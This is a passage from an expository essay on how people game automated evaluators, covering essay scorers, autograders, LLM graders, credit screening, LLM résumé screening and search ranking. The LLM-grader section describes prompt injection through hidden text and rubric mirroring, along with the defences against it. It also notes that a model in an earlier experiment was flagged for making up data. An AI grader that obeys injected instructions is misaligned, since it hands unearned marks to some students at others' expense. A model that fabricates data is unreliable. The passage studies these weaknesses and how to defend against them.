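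ETS then built a detector for Babel-generated essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe it as part of a repeated process in which developers respond to new strategies as they discover them. ETS received a patent on the detector in December 2023, which describes a classifier trained on a mixture of computer-generated nonsense and good-faith essays (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

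Perelman had two objections to the detector. The first was that the new version of e-rater flagged the nonsense essays but still gave them high scores. In one set of 20,000 BABEL essays, about three-quarters got a 5. This only matters where e-rater's score stands alone, because a flag that sends an essay to a human reader works regardless of the score. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that no student could use BABEL in an exam, so the detector catches something students don't do. Students can still pad their essays and memorise long words, and there is no obvious reason a classifier trained on gibberish would catch an essay that is merely padded.

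### Keywords on Edgenuity

In 2020, some American schoolchildren found a much simpler trick on Edgenuity, an online learning platform that more than 20,000 schools were using during the pandemic. They had no description of the grader, only the scores on their own assignments, which were real grades.

Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* quotes the original report from The Verge, a technology news site, about a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who got 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment. His mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, at first thought the teacher was harsh. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* recounts that he then told her the mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and that she realised a program was grading them.

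Simmons found by trial and error that two full sentences followed by a list of every keyword that might apply would get full marks. The Independent quotes her as saying that this worked on every assignment and that her son "went from an F to an A+ without learning a thing". According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, others discovered that they could get a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box.

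These are press reports about a few families and students, and short answers were only a small part of the work on Edgenuity. No teacher regraded the answers, so the only evidence that the boy learned nothing is his mother's word. A student who picks sensible keywords unaided may also know something about the topic. But the reports show that students need only a few queries to work out how a crude grader scores answers, and some students simply found keywords online.

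### What another attempt teaches

Students can revise and resubmit essays on Criterion, and many programming courses allow the same with an autograder, which runs a student's code on test cases and awards points for correct output. Suppose a student's program stops one item too early and passes seven of ten tests. She changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", resubmits and passes all ten. She may have noticed the mistake and understood it, or she may have tried each comparison sign in turn until the score went up.

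The code is now correct in either case, and a held-out judge who read it would agree. Kaggle entrants who improved their models in this way would have done what the organisers wanted. But a teacher wants to know what the student can do, and a submission can improve without the student learning anything. The teacher therefore can't tell from a rising score over several attempts whether the student was learning or guessing, even if the grader makes no errors.

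A new task without the automated grader can show whether repeated attempts at homework improve students' skill or only their marks. A teacher could give half the class unlimited attempts at automatically graded homework and the other half three, then set everyone the same new exercise under supervision, without the grader. If the first group had better homework scores but did no better on the exercise, the extra attempts raised their marks but not their skill.

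How much a student learns from a failed attempt probably depends on the feedback. From a score of 50 out of 100 with no comments, the Simmons family learned that a program was doing the grading, but they learned nothing about history. In the data-science experiment described earlier, a small model received a comment from the grader that it had broken a rule by making up data, and its next attempt was much better. A comment like that would also help a student on later assignments. A message identifying the failed test falls between the two, since it can direct the student to the faulty line or simply make guessing quicker.

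Students with an AI assistant may not need the autograder's feedback. Kaltchenko and Tiwana (2026), in *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, tried to design AI-resistant homework for a university course on programming quantum computers. Each student's version had its own numbers, the reference answers were hidden, and students had to run their code and write reflections. The researchers gave three of these assignments to ChatGPT in 50 separate sessions each. To imitate a student who makes minimal effort, they ran whatever code it wrote and pasted back error messages. All 150 submissions passed, although ChatGPT received no feedback from the grader.

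Only one version of each assignment was tested, so the 150 passes amount to three solved assignments. The graders were also undemanding, checking only that the written reflections existed or were long enough. Still, a limit on attempts would not have changed the outcome.

### Language models as graders

Large language models can now also grade essays. They respond to what an essay says and not just to its measurable features, so repeated paragraphs and strings of keywords should be less effective against them. But they have other problems.

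In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) used a language model to grade work for credit in a 24-student machine-learning course in Qatar in spring 2026. The model graded four assessments, including two in-class tests. Students submitted notebooks that combined code, charts and written analysis. The model drew up a marking scheme from the instructor's solution, relaxed criteria tied too closely to that solution, and graded each notebook against the revised scheme.

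The students couldn't query this grader. Before the deadline, they could run a separate check that told them only whether their notebook was readable and contained the expected questions. This protected them from an accidental zero without revealing how the model would judge their answers. Instructors reviewed every score before releasing it.

To see how much luck was involved, Hajizada and colleagues graded 23 students' first homework five times with each of four OpenAI models:

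| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest gap between one student's totals |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| gpt-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

The newer models did worse because of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Hajizada and colleagues could set it to zero for gpt-4.1, but the gpt-5 models required a value of at least 1. With unlimited submissions and a grader like gpt-5, a student could raise her mark by resubmitting the same notebook until it happened to score higher. Students in another university course, with more than 1,000 participants, compared being graded by a language model to "spinning a slot machine".

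The other new problem is that a student can give the grader instructions. E-rater processes a sentence asking for full marks like any other text. A language model receives the student's work and its own instructions in the same prompt, and it may treat part of the work as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Hajizada and colleagues cite research in which hidden text in a submission changed the grade. They also mention "rubric mirroring", in which a submission repeats the grading criteria. Edgenuity students did something similar when they pasted the question into the answer box.

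Their system separates the student's text from the instructions, removes invisible characters, flags any submission that contained them, and forces every score into the permitted range. These measures seem sensible but limited. Restricting the range prevents a mark of 110 out of 100, but not a mark of 100 for work that deserves 60. Removing invisible characters doesn't stop rubric mirroring, which a student can do in ordinary visible prose. The instructors' review matters more for attacks of this kind.

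### Do real candidates write nonsense?

Defenders of automated scoring can reply that hardly anyone writes gibberish in a real exam. ETS's evidence broadly supports them. For most of the groups it studied, the average scores from e-rater and from human raters were almost identical. If many candidates had been exploiting the program, the machine scores should have been noticeably higher than the human ones. In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) also found that e-rater had relatively little difficulty with three of the four writing tasks they examined.

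Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China scores more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS's researchers found no such difference for Taiwan, so native language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because students there memorise long passages to reproduce in the test. E-rater would score such a passage highly for its grammar and structure, while a human might notice that it doesn't quite answer the question.

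This explanation is plausible but unproven. A later ETS study of group differences found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and overvalued long essays, which could produce a gap without any coaching. If coaching is the cause, candidates are gaming the program with fluent, sensible English, which a nonsense detector won't catch. Human readers have an advantage because they see many essays from the same sitting. Perelman recalls an account of a placement test at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

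A second reply is that these programs are meant for practice with feedback. Perelman agreed with much of this and saw "immense potential" for computers as aids to revision, provided they didn't award the final marks. A student who pads her essay to raise her score on a practice program misleads only herself, but if the program also awards the grade, she gains an advantage over classmates who don't know the trick. Perelman worried that those classmates would mostly be poorer students, who can't afford test-preparation classes and believe the official advice to concentrate on critical thinking.

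### Second readers and hidden tests

The most obvious remedy is to have a person read the essay as well, but how well this works depends heavily on how the two scores are combined. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the GRE used e-rater only as a check. If its score matched the human reader's, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and only the human scores counted. ETS chose this arrangement partly because of the discrepancy for mainland China. By 2020, however, according to the ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores whenever the two closely agreed.

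Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and padding raises its e-rater score to 4. Under the first rule, the candidate gains nothing, because the mismatch only sends the essay to another human reader. Under the second, she gets 3.5 if a one-point difference counts as close agreement.

Replacing one of two human readers with e-rater also reduces accuracy somewhat, even when nobody is trying to game it. In the companion study, two readers' combined scores correlated at 0.38 with trained raters' judgments of the quality of the students' coursework. The correlation was 0.33 for one reader plus e-rater, 0.31 for one reader alone and 0.24 for e-rater alone. Adding e-rater to a single reader therefore improves accuracy slightly, and it costs much less than hiring a second reader.

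Limits on attempts are easy to impose, but they address only part of the problem. The writers who got e-rater to misscore their essays did so without seeing any trial scores, and the Edgenuity trick took very few. A strict limit also reduces the practice that honest students get. It makes the most sense for graders with a lot of random error.

*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes assessment closer to a Kaggle contest for programming courses. Students develop their programs on a public set of tests and are graded on a hidden set. They may use AI freely, but they earn extra credit only for results that a declared collection of AI-written solutions hasn't already achieved.

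The scoring rule measures how much a student's program adds to the range of scores the best AI solution covers. Suppose the instructor rates programs from 0 to 1 on speed and memory efficiency, and the best AI solution gets 0.6 and 0.8. That solution covers every combination of scores up to those values, a rectangle with an area of 0.48. A student's program that gets 0.8 and 0.7 extends the covered area by 0.2 × 0.7, so her surplus is 0.14. If she submits the AI's solution, her surplus is zero.

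Shrivastava planned to try this in a course at Rice University in autumn 2026. The hidden tests should make it harder to tune a program to the public ones, but they can't show whether the student understands what she submitted. Shrivastava therefore suggests adding design reports and oral checks. Kaltchenko and Tiwana recommend asking students to modify their own program under supervision, or to predict what it will do before they run it. They haven't yet compared these methods, which all take an instructor's time for every student.

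## Loan and job applicants learning the screening rule

Few people can apply for the same loan ten times to see what works, but borrowers learn how lenders decide from online advice and from friends who have applied. One person's application therefore serves as another's query. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected people's data to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring formula. Lenders know that applicants do this, and many theoretical papers study how lenders should set their rules in response.

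### The lender moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict success. Once parents know this rule, they can raise the number by keeping books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model such situations as a game with two moves:

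1. The lender publishes a rule *f*, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (approve) or −1 (reject).
2. An applicant with features *x* changes them to whichever *u* maximises *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*), where *c*(*x*, *u*) is the cost of the change.

Going from rejection to approval is worth 2 to the applicant, so she changes her features only if she can reach an approved set for less than 2. The lender wants its decisions to match what applicants deserved before they changed anything.

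Suppose a lender rates 1,000 loan applicants on a financial index, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The applicants who would repay are exactly those at 60 or above. Raising the index by one point costs an applicant 0.2, so she will raise it by at most 10 points.

If the lender sets the cut-off at 60, the 100 applicants with an index between 50 and 60 raise it to 60. The lender approves them all, and none of them repays. Applicants below 50 don't raise their index because reaching 60 would cost too much, and those above 60 have no reason to change theirs.

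A lender that expects this can set the cut-off at 70 instead. Applicants between 60 and 70 then raise their scores to 70, while those below 60 find it too expensive. Every decision is correct, but 100 people who deserved a loan all along have to spend an average of 1 to get it, half of what approval is worth to them. Researchers call this the social burden of a strategy-proof rule.

The higher cut-off also works less well if some people find it harder to raise their index. Suppose half the applicants in every range pay 0.4 per point, perhaps because they have less money to move around, so they can climb only 5 points. With the cut-off at 70, the lender rejects 25 of them who would have repaid (those between 60 and 65). Lowering the cut-off to 65 would get them approved, but also 25 people between 55 and 60 who can climb more easily and won't repay. Any cut-off from 65 to 70 produces 25 mistakes,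 and no other cut-off produces fewer, so moving it within that range only changes how many are rejections of people who would have repaid and how many are approvals of people who won't.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", meaning that a change costs the price of the new features minus the value of the old ones. With such costs, a rule's effect depends only on its cheapest approved profile. Everyone who can reach that profile for less than 2 will do so, so the lender is effectively choosing a single cut-off, as in the example. Hardt and colleagues also prove that, for general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

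### Extra credit cards and smaller debts

In this game, every change applicants make counts as gaming, because the lender's decisions are scored by the applicants' original features. In real life, some changes make a person more likely to repay.

Suppose an applicant owes $3,000 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit, so she is using 60 per cent of her available credit. She can halve that figure by paying off $1,500 or by opening a second card with the same limit. Both changes look the same to a lender that considers only the percentage, but the new card does nothing to help her repay a loan. The new card is also much cheaper, so she will probably choose it.

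Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can make honest effort the most attractive option. Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and some homework. An hour of studying raises both scores by 2 points. An hour of cheating raises the test score by 3, and an hour of copying answers raises the homework score by 3. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. But if each counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. When scores rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice as long as the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

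This works because the student would need 80 minutes of dishonest effort, 40 cheating and 40 copying, to match one hour of studying. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could persuade a rational student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison determines in general whether such a scheme can induce the desired effort. If any can, a simple weighted sum can too.

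A lender could apply the same idea by also considering the applicant's total debt. Paying off $1,500 improves both figures, but opening a new card doesn't reduce the debt.

However, applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off may be hard to persuade to improve rather than manipulate. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, and improvement, which takes more effort but is reliable. Applicants close to the cut-off choose manipulation in every type of equilibrium. Those further away choose improvement if it takes little enough effort. Moving the cut-off changes which applicants fall into each group, but the pattern depends only on how much effort the two options take and how effective they are.

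### The price of opacity

A lender could try to keep its screening rule secret instead of designing one that withstands gaming. Bank regulators face the same choice with their own models. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Ghalme and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret can leave the lender worse off than publishing it.

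"Strategic Classification in the Dark" defines the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their best guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. This difference can be large even if the guess is very good.

Assume again that everyone can climb 10 points, but that the lender now hides its cut-off of 70. Applicants infer from other people's results that it is 69. Their guess is wrong for only 1 per cent of the original population, the people between 69 and 70. But everyone between 60 and 69 now raises their index to exactly 69, and those between 69 and 70 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The lender rejects all 100 of them, so a one-point misunderstanding raises its error rate from zero to 10 per cent.

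Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the cut-off is 71, only the ten between 60 and 61 give up, although the others spend more than they need to. People who know they are guessing would probably aim a little high, so the example may exaggerate the danger.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the error rate if it changes the decisions on a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Suppose a lender makes mistakes on 3 per cent of applicants when it publishes its rule, and secrecy reverses its decisions on 10 per cent. The reversals can correct mistakes for at most 3 per cent of applicants. For at least 7 per cent, they turn a correct decision into a wrong one, so the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

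### Loan applicants in the dark

To estimate how large this effect might be in practice, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where individuals lend to one another. They used Hardt and colleagues' method to build the lender's rule from six features, including available credit and the length of the applicant's credit history. The requests were real, but the researchers simulated how applicants would respond. They also treated Prosper's own risk scores as the truth, so we can't tell from the results who would have repaid.

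An ordinary rule classified 84 per cent of requests correctly when nobody changed anything. The strategy-proof rule came close to this when the simulated applicants knew and responded to it. When each applicant had to infer the rule from a small sample of other people's results, accuracy was about 9 points lower. With 4,096 results per applicant, the gap was still about 4 points. Many applicants with large samples changed the right features but stopped just short of approval.

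Applicants with the least information suffered most. When applicants had the smallest samples, the lender wrongly rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule.

Ghalme and colleagues then looked at how this could affect people with few social connections. Prosper's data include a network of its users' social links, so the researchers let applicants learn from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Of the five applicants they describe, one would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with a manageable change to her features, but she had few connections and wrongly concluded that the change needed was too large.

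Five chosen cases can't show how common such outcomes are. The evidence from the sample sizes is stronger, and it supports the point that secrecy favours people who can observe many decisions, even though they may not be better borrowers.

### When secrecy helps the lender

The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the lender in the example had kept its original cut-off of 60, which ignores gaming, and applicants believed it was 59. The unqualified applicants between 49 and 59 would raise their scores to 59, and the lender would correctly reject them. Secrecy would then prevent 100 mistakes, whereas the same one-point misunderstanding caused 100 when the lender had raised its cut-off to allow for gaming.

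Even a lender that has chosen the best rule to publish can benefit from keeping part of it secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and applicants deserve approval from 1.9 upwards. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. The best cut-off to publish is 2. Everyone who starts above 1 then moves up to 2, and the lender wrongly approves the 45 per cent of applicants who started between 1 and 1.9.

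Now suppose applicants think there is a 90 per cent chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2, and the lender confirms only that it is one of the two. An applicant at 1.5 expects a net gain of 0.6 from moving to 1.8 (0.9 minus 0.3) and 0.5 from moving to 2 (1 minus 0.5). She moves to 1.8, and the lender rejects her because the cut-off is 2. An applicant at 1.95 believes she already has a 90 per cent chance of approval, but she can make it certain by moving only 0.05, so she moves to 2. Everyone between 1.9 and 2 does the same and nobody below 1.9 does, so every decision is correct.

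The trick depends on applicants being badly misinformed. If a few of those who stopped at 1.8 compared their rejections, they would realise that the cut-off was 2, and the lender's accuracy would return to 55 per cent. Disclosing part of a rule can also be useful in more ordinary ways. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a technology company that tells candidates which programming topics an interview will cover. In favourable cases, this helps qualified candidates pass without giving unqualified ones enough information to do the same.

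If the lender keeps changing its rule, applicants may respond to old versions of it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can see only past rules, such as students who see last year's university admission cut-offs. The applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or about ten if γ is 0.9. In others, the multiplier depends on how many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. These results assume the worst possible sequence of applicants, so an ordinary lender would probably do better.

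### Choosing the rule at random

A lender can also publish its whole screening process and still leave applicants uncertain about which rule they will face. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, propose that the lender announce two rules and pick one at random for each application.

Suppose one rule is based on savings and the other on available credit, and faking either costs an applicant 1.2. If the lender used only the savings rule, she would gain by faking savings, because approval is worth 2 more to her than rejection. If the lender picks a rule by coin toss, faking one of them gives her only half a chance of approval, which is worth 1. Faking both is worth 2 but costs 2.4, so she is better off faking neither.

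Geary and Gouk used simulated applicants to test pairs of decision trees (rules made up of a series of yes-or-no questions) on three datasets, two about credit and one about houses. At the level of gaming difficulty that favoured it most, the random pair was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The advantage disappeared when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody did. Adding a third or fourth tree helped little.

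They also compared this approach with hiding a single tree. At first, the hidden tree did at least as well as the published pair. But the simulated applicants shared their results, and on the credit-card data 100 reports were enough to bring the hidden tree's accuracy below the pair's, even though 5 per cent of the reports were false. Sharing results doesn't defeat the random pair, because applicants already know everything except how the coin will land.

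Whether the lender should toss the coin before or after applicants respond depends on the problem. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, consider a lender that is still learning which rule works best and faces the worst possible sequence of applicants. They find that the lender does better if applicants see which rule it has drawn before they respond, because its average number of excess mistakes per applicant then approaches zero over time. The lender has no such guarantee if it draws the rule afterwards.

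Geary and Gouk acknowledge an obvious drawback of random rules, which is that two identical applicants can get different decisions. Applicants also have to trust that the lender really chooses the rule at random. And if people can reapply freely, a persistent applicant can keep trying until the lender draws a rule she passes, much as the student could hand in the luckiest of her ten drafts.

### Résumés written by the screening model

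Job applicants sometimes have more direct access to the evaluator than borrowers do. If an employer screens résumés with a widely available language model, an applicant can ask the same model to write hers. She doesn't need to know the employer's instructions or see any scores.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether applicants would benefit from having the screening model write their résumé summary. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common and had several models rewrite each opening summary from the rest of the résumé, within length limits. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the stronger one. It saw only the two summaries, in random order, without a job description.

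The five larger models strongly favoured their own summaries over human ones. Xu and colleagues measure this preference as the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one, after adjusting for measurable features of the writing. The gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times out of 100. Much smaller models showed little or no preference.

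Statistical adjustments can't fully separate a model's bias toward its own summaries from good writing, since the model may write clearer summaries. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to compare some of the pairs. The three models tested this way still tended to choose their own summaries when people thought the human-written ones were better.

It is less clear that an applicant needs to use exactly the same model as the employer. When the models compared their own summaries with another model's, the preferences were much weaker and less consistent. GPT-4o even preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a general preference for text written by language models, and most applicants could get it without knowing which one the employer uses. (Similar preferences matter when language models judge other models in training.)

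Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, two versions for each of five candidates. Versions the model had written were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The difference was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

They tried two remedies. One was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other was to add two small models and let the majority decide. The gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

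| Screening model | No remedy | Told to ignore authorship | Majority vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The comparison misleadingly makes the majority vote look much better. Adding two judges who tossed coins would halve the gap, but it would also make the panel worse at recognising a strong candidate. The small models may be having a similar effect. An employer would need to check that the panel still picks the right people before relying on it.

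Applicants could gain from rewording even if the screening model had no preference for its own style. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created candidates with known levels of competence and presented each one in several ways, discarding any version that changed the underlying evidence. They tested six models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at judging competence, yet changes in presentation alone reversed 29.6 per cent of its decisions between pairs of candidates, and 41.4 per cent of Mistral-7B's.

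An applicant with her own copy of such a model could try different versions of her résumé until one did well. Chen and Xiao didn't test this, and their applicants made no attempt to find the best wording. They measured how unstable the decisions are, using small models that an employer might not choose. Both résumé studies are laboratory experiments, so they don't show how often real applicants win interviews this way.

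### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Evidence from real hiring comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short, mostly remote jobs. The evaluators are human employers, who read each applicant's short proposal and asking price. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal tailored to a job description with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, applicants who spent more time on their proposals were more likely to complete the job. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job than average improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would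 finish the job.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the tool's effects more directly, using about 5.8 million applications. Only members with certain paid plans could use the tool, so the study could compare people with and without access. Using it made proposals 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. People whose earlier proposals were the least tailored gained the most, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. Access may also have raised applicants' chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 per cent, but this result wasn't robust.

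Employers began to adapt within a month. The correlation between how well a proposal was tailored and whether the applicant heard back fell by 52 per cent, with a larger drop among employers who had hired recently. Proposals written without the tool lost value too, because employers couldn't distinguish them from the others. The correlation between hearing back and an applicant's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22 per cent.

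How much harm this did is uncertain. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before language models, then simulated it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the tool appeared. But five months may be too short for an effect to appear, and a change in who gets hired may not show up in overall figures.

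Writing help doesn't always harm employers. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which writing assistance without generative AI improved workers' chances of getting hired and left employers just as satisfied. Their own data suggest that effort still helps. Most applicants submitted the tool's drafts almost unchanged, but the same applicant was more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing.

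Reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but it may not be a good substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in workers' ability. Relying on reputation also favours workers with a record on the site over newcomers, who could once make their case with a carefully written proposal.

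## Websites and search ranking

A search engine can't limit website owners' tests the way Kaggle caps submissions, because it can't hide its rankings from owners without hiding them from everyone else. Suppose a hotel owner wants her page to come first when people search for "quiet hotel Bath". She rewrites the opening paragraph, waits for the search engine to read the page again and searches for the phrase herself. If her page has moved up from ninth to sixth, she keeps the change.

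A website owner can also read every page that ranks above hers, whereas a job applicant rarely sees the successful applicant's cover letter.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a website to raise its position in search results. Some changes make a page more useful, such as adding room prices or directions from the station. Others only imitate what the ranker, the program that orders the results, rewards. Practitioners call legitimate changes white-hat SEO, which *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2021) defines as changes that aren't spam and don't make the page worse. Black-hat SEO includes tricks listed in a Google patent, such as repeating keywords, hiding text by matching its colour to the background, and redirecting visitors to an unrelated page.

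White-hat changes can still be gaming. If a hotel owner works "quiet hotel Bath" into three headings, her page becomes neither worse nor more useful.

### Links as recommendations

A website owner controls every word on her own page, so a ranker that only counts words is easy to fool. Google's founders also used links from other people's pages, which seemed harder to fake. Their formula, PageRank, treats each link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well recommended.

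Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. If a page that nobody links to has a score of 1, the formula is

score = 1 + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link to this one, of their score ÷ their number of links).

A page's score is proportional to how often an imaginary reader would visit it. At each step, the reader either follows a link, with a probability usually set to 0.85, or jumps to a random page.

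Suppose two pages link to the hotel. A newspaper page has a score of 40 and ten links, so it passes on 4. A travel blog has a score of 10 and five links, so it passes on 2. The hotel's score is 1 + 0.85 × 6, or 6.1. Because every score depends on others, the search engine starts with a guess and recalculates all the scores until they stop changing.

The owner of a rival hotel can beat this with a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to link to another page. He creates 100 pages that each link only to his hotel's page. Nobody links to them, so each has a score of 1, but together they raise his hotel's score to 1 + 0.85 × 100, or 86. If his hotel's page links back to all 100 pages and to nothing else, it raises their scores, which in turn raises its own score to about 310.

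According to another patent, *Ranking documents based on a series of document graphs*, PageRank is especially vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on what people search for. The same farm therefore helps the rival in every search. The patent also describes a subtler trick, in which a spammer publishes a useful page with hidden links to spam pages. Honest people link to the useful page, and the hidden links pass some of the rank it gains to the spam pages.

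### The score in the toolbar

For years, Google's browser toolbar showed a rounded PageRank score, from 1 to 10, for the page on the screen, which helped link buyers judge which links were worth paying for. Link sellers often used this score to attract website owners who wanted to rise quickly, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms Toolbar PageRank is No More*. The score was useful to them because it isolated one ingredient of the ranking, whereas a page's position in the results can move for many reasons, including changes to rival pages.

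Google stopped updating the toolbar score long before removing it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Really Kills Off Toolbar PageRank* (2016) dates the last update to December 2013 and describes that update as accidental. In March 2016, the Google analyst John Mueller confirmed that Google would remove the score (Search Engine Watch, *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar*, 2016). It disappeared on April 15 (Schwartz, *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark*, 2016).

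Google told Search Engine Land that it still used PageRank internally (*Google has confirmed it is removing Toolbar PageRank*), so links kept their value. Removing the toolbar score probably made little difference, because it hadn't responded to new links for more than two years. Nobody seems to have measured whether link buying declined.

### Fifty-two students and a hidden ranker

On the real web, it is hard to tell why an owner changed a page or why its rank moved, so Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, set up a contest among 52 students on an information retrieval course. Each student competed on three of 31 search phrases, usually against four others. The students began with an example of a relevant text and wrote their own texts of up to 150 words. Over eight rounds, they saw the previous round's ranking and all the competing texts, and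 could then revise. High ranks earned credit towards the course grade.

The students knew only that the ranking formula would penalise poor writing and put exact copies last. They didn't know which features it used.

Raifer and colleagues found that losers imitated winners. They looked at texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and measured features such as the share of words that came from the search phrase. Texts that started above or below the winners on a feature moved towards the winners' value. Over time, the texts tended to repeat the search phrase more and use a narrower range of words.

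This imitation was regular enough to make the results predictable. Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict which of one round's losers would win the next, using only how each text had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner. It classified 87.8 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 75.3 per cent for a rule that always predicted another loss.

Copying the winner is sensible for someone who can't see the ranking formula. Suppose the ranker places a text lower the further its share of search words is from some ideal. A student whose text contains 2 per cent search words loses to an otherwise identical one with 6 per cent. The ideal must be above 2 per cent, so using fewer search words can only hurt her, and 6 per cent is the only value she knows to be better. Raifer and colleagues prove that, with simple rankers of this kind, moving towards the last winner limits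 how much an author could regret her choice. The students behaved as if they faced such a ranker, although the real one was more complicated.

### When the winner doesn't deserve to win

Whether imitating the winner improves the texts depends on why the winner won. To test this, Goren and colleagues ran 240 five-round competitions with 100 students, and in many of them put a text of their own in first place, whatever its score. For the search phrase "barbados", the imaginary searcher wanted the island's history, but one planted text was about two pirates.

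When the planted texts were irrelevant, the students' own texts became significantly less relevant than in competitions without a planted text, as judged by five annotators. Other planted texts were relevant but covered only a narrow subtopic, such as the Barbados flag, and the students' texts drifted towards that subtopic. In other competitions, Goren and colleagues used a ranker that favoured the subtopic instead of planting texts, which had a somewhat stronger effect.

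A search engine has no reason to plant bad pages, but a systematic error in its ranker could have the same effect. A page would rank highly because of the error, and competing sites would copy it.

Imitation of top-ranked pages can also harm searchers when those pages deserve their rank. Suppose 60 per cent of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40 per cent want the animal. A ranker that orders pages by their probability of being relevant puts the car pages first. Authors who want the top place then write about cars, and good pages about the animal become scarce. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, prove that this standard way of ranking can be suboptimal once authors respond to it. Adding some randomness to the ranking can preserve more variety.

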